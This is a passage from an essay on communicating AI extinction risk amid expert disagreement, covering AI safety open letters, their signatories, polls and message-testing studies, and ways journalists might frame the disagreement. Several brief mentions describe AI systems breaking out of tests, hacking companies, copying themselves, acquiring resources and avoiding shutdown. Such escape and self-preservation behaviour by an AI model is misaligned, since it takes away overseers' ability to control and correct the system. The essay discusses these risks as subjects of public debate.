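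Governments restricted lead and CFCs, and California passed SB 53, while experts were still arguing. One explanation is that expert disagreement reduces public support only slightly. If 75 percent of the public supports a measure and news of disagreement has the average effect from the meta-analysis (*d* = −0.12), support would fall to about 71 percent, which is still a large majority.

Governments also made many of these decisions with little public attention. Judges and officials settled the lead rule, and ozone was not a leading public concern in the United States around the time governments signed the Montreal Protocol. But famous cases over-represent measures that passed, so they can't show that disagreement is harmless.

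Expert disagreement matters more when public opinion is closely divided. If 52 percent of voters supported a long pause in AI development, the same shift would reduce support to about 47 percent, and the pause would lose a referendum. The public is more likely to be closely divided on costly measures than on reporting rules, and AI experts also disagree most about costly measures.

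## How AI risk is described to the public while experts disagree

Experts do not agree on extinction risk, so people who want to warn the public about AI have often gathered signatures for short statements instead of citing a consensus. Who signs depends a great deal on how much action the statement proposes.

### What the signatories agreed to

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model at the time. Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed it, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

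Two months later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which called for much less. It describes reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but proposes no measures and gives no probability. People who wanted to ban advanced AI and people who were racing to build it could therefore both sign it. More than 350 people had signed by the day it appeared, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

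| Statement | Request | Prominent signatories | What signatories could still disagree about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training more powerful systems for at least six months | Bengio, Russell, Musk | What should happen after the pause |
| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, heads of three leading AI companies | The size of the risk and every measure against it |
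| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon | How to enforce the ban, and how soon it would matter |
| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | US support for international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development | Anthropic's chief executive; chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI | Whether and when to use the tools |

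The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* makes a strong demand and has broad support. It has more than 71,000 signatures, including 5,000 from another group's petition. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists supporters as different as Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But none of the first ten people on the list ran an AI company.

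The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety, but the statement doesn't define "broad". If a quarter of specialists still had doubts, the ban would presumably stay, which is what its supporters would want if a mistake could kill everyone. However, a company that stood to lose from superintelligence would have a reason to prolong the ban by paying for doubts about the technology's safety, much as tobacco companies paid for dissent to delay restrictions.

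*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, describes an exchange about a ban on building superintelligence. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that a ban would need a global body with enormous power, and that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, replied that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Tegmark is right that people can state an aim before they have a plan. But their signatures then show support only for the aim, and Ball is right that support might shrink once there is a plan.

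Ball did sign "Pacing the Frontier" nine months later, by then working at OpenAI. He said he didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. The organisers had asked for preparation, which a person can support without supporting a ban.

Campaigners cannot always predict which wording will widen support. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the 2025 statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. The condition for lifting the ban bothered him because he couldn't see how research could proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed the condition was there to win over people like Ball.

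### One letter, many reasons

"Pacing the Frontier" is an incompletely theorised agreement, and the signatories' comments show how much they disagree. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think AI was yet advancing dangerously fast. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. Their comments appear in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control* told readers plainly that the signatories disagree.

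Fortune (2026) called the open letter from frontier lab employees "notably careful and slightly vague". Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticised it clause by clause. For example, he thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of tests and hack other companies, while some signatories meant machines that replace humanity. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous. He defends the ambiguity because fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter.

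Mowshowitz's defence is persuasive as long as people use the letter only to support its requests. A government can start work on verification without deciding which of those dangers is real. But a campaigner who later cites the letter as support for slowing down would attribute to Hadfield and Sawyer a view they took care not to express.

### Why a list of signatures is not a survey

A petition records only the people who agree. At launch, about 4 percent of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces. The share was 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic employed about a fifth of the three companies' staff but supplied half of their signatures. The count used staff numbers from LinkedIn, which include salespeople and recruiters, so the share among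 researchers may have been higher.

The other 96 percent did not necessarily disagree. Some may not have seen the letter, and others may have worried about their careers, since nearly a quarter of those who signed at launch withheld their names. The letter shows that many senior people in the industry want the option to slow down. Finding out what share of the industry wants it would require surveying a random sample and letting people answer no.

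Very large petitions have the same limitation. Scripps News reports that more than a million people have signed the Pro-Human Declaration, which calls for meaningful human control of AI. Even if all of them were American adults, they would be about 0.4 percent of the country's adult population.

Agreement with the 2023 sentence has varied widely between the groups surveyed. In a Rethink Priorities survey, 59 percent of Americans agreed with it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports agreement of 70 percent among US voters in July 2023, about 40 percent among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, and 93 percent among people who had come to hear Soares talk about his book in March 2026.

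The organisers of these statements wanted to create common knowledge, not to measure opinion. Common knowledge means that people know a fact and also know that everyone else knows it. Suppose the staff of two companies would each support a slowdown if the other company joined, but each group believes the other wants to race. A public list of signatories can correct that belief even if it is weak evidence of how common the view is.

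### What tests of AI messages have found

The 2023 sentence relied on the authority of the people who signed it. AI Impacts tested a similar appeal in an informal poll of about 570 Americans (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*). Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates.

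The number in the argument may explain this. According to a reader's comment on the poll, the argument said experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5 percent. Participants' own estimates had averaged 24 percent, with a median of 11 percent, so many of them could reasonably have found the experts' figure reassuring. The ranking is also unreliable, because only about 45 people in the main round read each argument. A dummy argument, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, ranked third for how compelling people found it.

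In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. In the main round of 500, without counterarguments, 20 percent raised their estimates and 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap this large would still appear in about one poll in fifteen. The first round's shift is less likely to be chance. However, AI Impacts describes the exercise as "small and scrappy", and it did not randomly assign people to see counterarguments.

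Counterarguments do not always have this effect. At the Harvard event, the moderator put objections to Soares, and the audience's median estimate still rose from about 50 to about 70 percent. Soares could answer the objections, whereas the counterarguments in the poll went unanswered. The audience had also chosen to attend, and Soares is a co-author of the study.

The one formal test of consensus messages about AI used messages about its benefits. In two preregistered experiments, *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that these messages indirectly increased support for AI research. They raised perceived agreement, which in turn raised hope and favourable beliefs about AI. As in the climate experiments, an indirect path is weaker evidence than a direct difference between groups. The result may suggest that AI companies could use consensus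 messages too, but it doesn't show that a message about danger would increase support for regulation.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examines why people rejected the 2023 statement. Of those who disagreed, 36 percent said other problems mattered more, 23.4 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 21.6 percent thought AI was not a threat yet. Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war. Someone who objects to that comparison might still support safety tests, so opposition to the statement overstates opposition to policy. The comments date from 2023, when one respondent cited Siri's unreliable dictation as evidence, and fewer people might now say that AI is not a threat yet.

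Tone also affected responses in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Fearful messages raised perceived risk the most, but hopeful ones increased support for regulation the most, partly because they made regulation seem more likely to work. Fearful messages had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. Campaigners who want audits might therefore choose different messages about the same danger than those who want a pause.

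*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,063 Americans repeatedly chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. The method only ranks messages, so the lowest-ranked may still persuade people. The researchers, who work for groups that want to mobilise the public, recommend talking about everyday harms to build demand for regulation. This may work, but a law to protect children from chatbots would do little about loss of control. People recruited for one cause may also feel misled if campaigns count them as supporters of another.

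The most recent test was a set of focus groups in July and August 2026, reported in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), which names no client and does not give the number of participants. In the first round, participants supported six measures, including incident reports and government testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei worked fairly well in convincing liberals, but not conservatives, that catastrophe was a real concern. In the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which persuaded many more people.

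The comparison is suggestive at best, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and used no control group. But it fits the poll by AI Impacts, in which citing experts also did poorly. People may find it easier to judge an event than a stranger's estimate of a probability.

### Four ways to report the same disagreement

Journalists and officials usually have only a few sentences to describe AI risk. The four passages below draw on the same findings, discussed earlier, from the AI Impacts survey of researchers, the study of measures by Uuk and colleagues, and the Forecasting Research Institute's work with sceptical and concerned participants.

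A headline of consensus might read:

> AI scientists agree that the technology could wipe out humanity, and they want tighter controls before it is too late.

This description is the least accurate of the four. Most researchers would accept that AI "could" cause extinction if the word covers a 1 percent chance, but many readers will take it to mean that extinction is likely. One prominent sceptic is enough to rebut the claim that scientists agree. Real headlines make similar mistakes. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that "America's AI architects are converging on a chilling consensus" that progress may soon demand a slowdown. Many of the industry's leaders had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", but only about 4 percent of staff had signed it, which is not a consensus, and the letter asked only for the ability to slow down.

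Exaggerating agreement can also damage trust in claims that are true. A reader who discovers that about half of the surveyed researchers put the risk below 10 percent may doubt that experts favour incident reporting. Overreach can also hurt other people's arguments. Mowshowitz thinks that critics used the 2023 pause letter for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, including people who had never wanted a pause. Nobody seems to have measured how much trust is lost when consensus on AI is exaggerated, but a campaigner who exaggerates it risks that loss for a message that has done little to increase support for policy even where the consensus is real.

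A report of the range of estimates might read:

AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a survey of 1,580 of them, about half put the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control at 10 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 25 percent or more. Only about a tenth of those invited replied.

This passage is the most accurate description of opinion about the risk. Its effect on readers is hard to predict, because a figure of 10 percent may alarm someone who had never thought about extinction and reassure someone who had guessed 30 percent. Critics can object, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that no validated method supports such probabilities. That objection does not apply to the passage, which reports what researchers believe without claiming that they are right, but it would apply if the writer shortened the passage to "AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone".

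A report of agreement on measures might read:

Specialists disagree about how dangerous AI is, but many support the same precautions. In one study, more than 60 percent of 76 experts thought that incident reporting, outside audits and pre-release risk assessments would each be effective against several kinds of serious harm. Researchers are split, however, on whether to slow AI development.

This passage is accurate if its last sentence stays in. Without that sentence, readers could conclude that experts think reports and audits are enough, which the study did not test. The passage is probably the most useful one for policy, since the focus groups supported specific measures regardless of their views on catastrophe, and the experiment on genetically modified food suggests that agreement matters more when it bears directly on the decision. A critic could reasonably ask who would carry out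 the audits and what they would cost. The writer can answer by describing a particular proposal, but must then check that the experts supported that proposal and not just audits in general.

A conditional statement might read:

Forecasters disagree about whether AI will escape human control. The danger will be harder to dismiss if independent testers find a system that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and easier to dismiss if they search thoroughly until 2030 and find none.

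A conditional statement is accurate as long as the writer doesn't promise that the test will settle the argument. The forecasters expected the answer to bring their estimates only slightly closer together. Nobody has tested how the public responds to such statements, but they may suit people who think AI is "not yet" a threat, because they don't require anyone to believe that it is one today. They also let later events serve as tests. The Hugging Face incident could have been one, rather than only a frightening story, if officials had told the public in advance what sort of break-in would worry them.

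A conditional statement is hard to rebut before its condition is met, but people may later argue about whether it has been met, so the wording needs to be specific. "If AI becomes dangerous, governments should act" is almost empty. Writers also need to separate forecasts from recommendations. The recommendation "If testers find such a system, regulators should stop its release" depends on how much delay the public will accept, and a news report should attribute it to somebody.

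For most purposes, the range and the agreed measures work best together. Readers who see only the range may think that nobody knows what to do, and they may not realize how worried many researchers are if they see only the measures. The conditional is worth adding when a specific test or proposed law gives it a definite trigger.

### When equal time misleads

Reporters who want to avoid exaggerating agreement may invite one speaker from each side. This misled readers about climate change for years by making a small minority of scientists look like half of the field. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) studied articles on global warming in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that about half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural variation alone explains it.

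Whether equal time misleads the public about AI depends on the claim. Equal time is fair on whether the risk is at least 10 percent, because the AI Impacts respondents split 51 to 49. It is misleading on whether technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks at all, because 77 percent of the people in Field's survey agreed that they should. On the pace of development, two speakers are too few, because researchers split into three groups of similar size: faster, slower and about the same.

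A debate between someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe and someone who thinks it almost impossible creates a different distortion, because it leaves out most of the field. Soares wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent or a 90 percent or higher chance of destroying civilisation, which sounds like two camps of similar size. But the mean answer in the AI Impacts survey was 18.3 percent, so at most about a fifth of respondents can have given 90 percent or more, even if everyone else answered zero. The real share must be smaller, since half of all respondents gave at least 10 percent.

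A minority view can still deserve attention, because it may have the better argument behind it. A reporter can interview Soares or LeCun at length and explain his reasoning, as long as the reporter also tells the audience how many specialists agree with him and on which claim.
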